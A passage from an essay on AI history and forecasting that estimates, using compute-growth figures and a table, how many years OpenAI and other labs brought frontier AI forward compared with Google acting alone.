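Without these labs, Google would still have had Google Brain, the transformer and the money, and it would probably have kept Sutskever. It would have built chatbots like Meena and LaMDA, and some of its researchers would have left in frustration to sell their own. But nobody with billions to spend would have been convinced, before there was any product, that larger language models might lead to AGI. Google had most of what it needed, but it held back until the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT put it under pressure.

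Rearranging the formula also shows how different growth would have had to be for a given gain. The table assumes that effective compute grew fivefold each year for the ten years to 2026.

| Time gained | Growth needed without the labs |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 times a year |
| 1 year | 4.3 times a year |
| 2 years | 3.8 times a year |
| 4 years | 3.2 times a year |

If these labs brought frontier AI forward by two years, growth without them would have been 3.8 times a year instead of 5. This small difference is about as large as the uncertainty in Epoch AI's measurement of the actual rate, so an acceleration of this size could easily go undetected. A gain of four years would require much slower growth without the labs, with Google and the others investing far less over the decade than they could afford. Remmelt Ellen's guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least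 a few years is therefore possible, but it is hard to reconcile with Meena, LaMDA and Character.AI, which all appeared before ChatGPT.

Without the three labs, frontier AI seems most likely to have been delayed by one to two years. This estimate allows six months to a year for the bet on GPT-3, and about as long again for other companies to discover that the public wanted such models. The delay could have been only a few months if Google was closer to changing its mind than its behaviour suggests.
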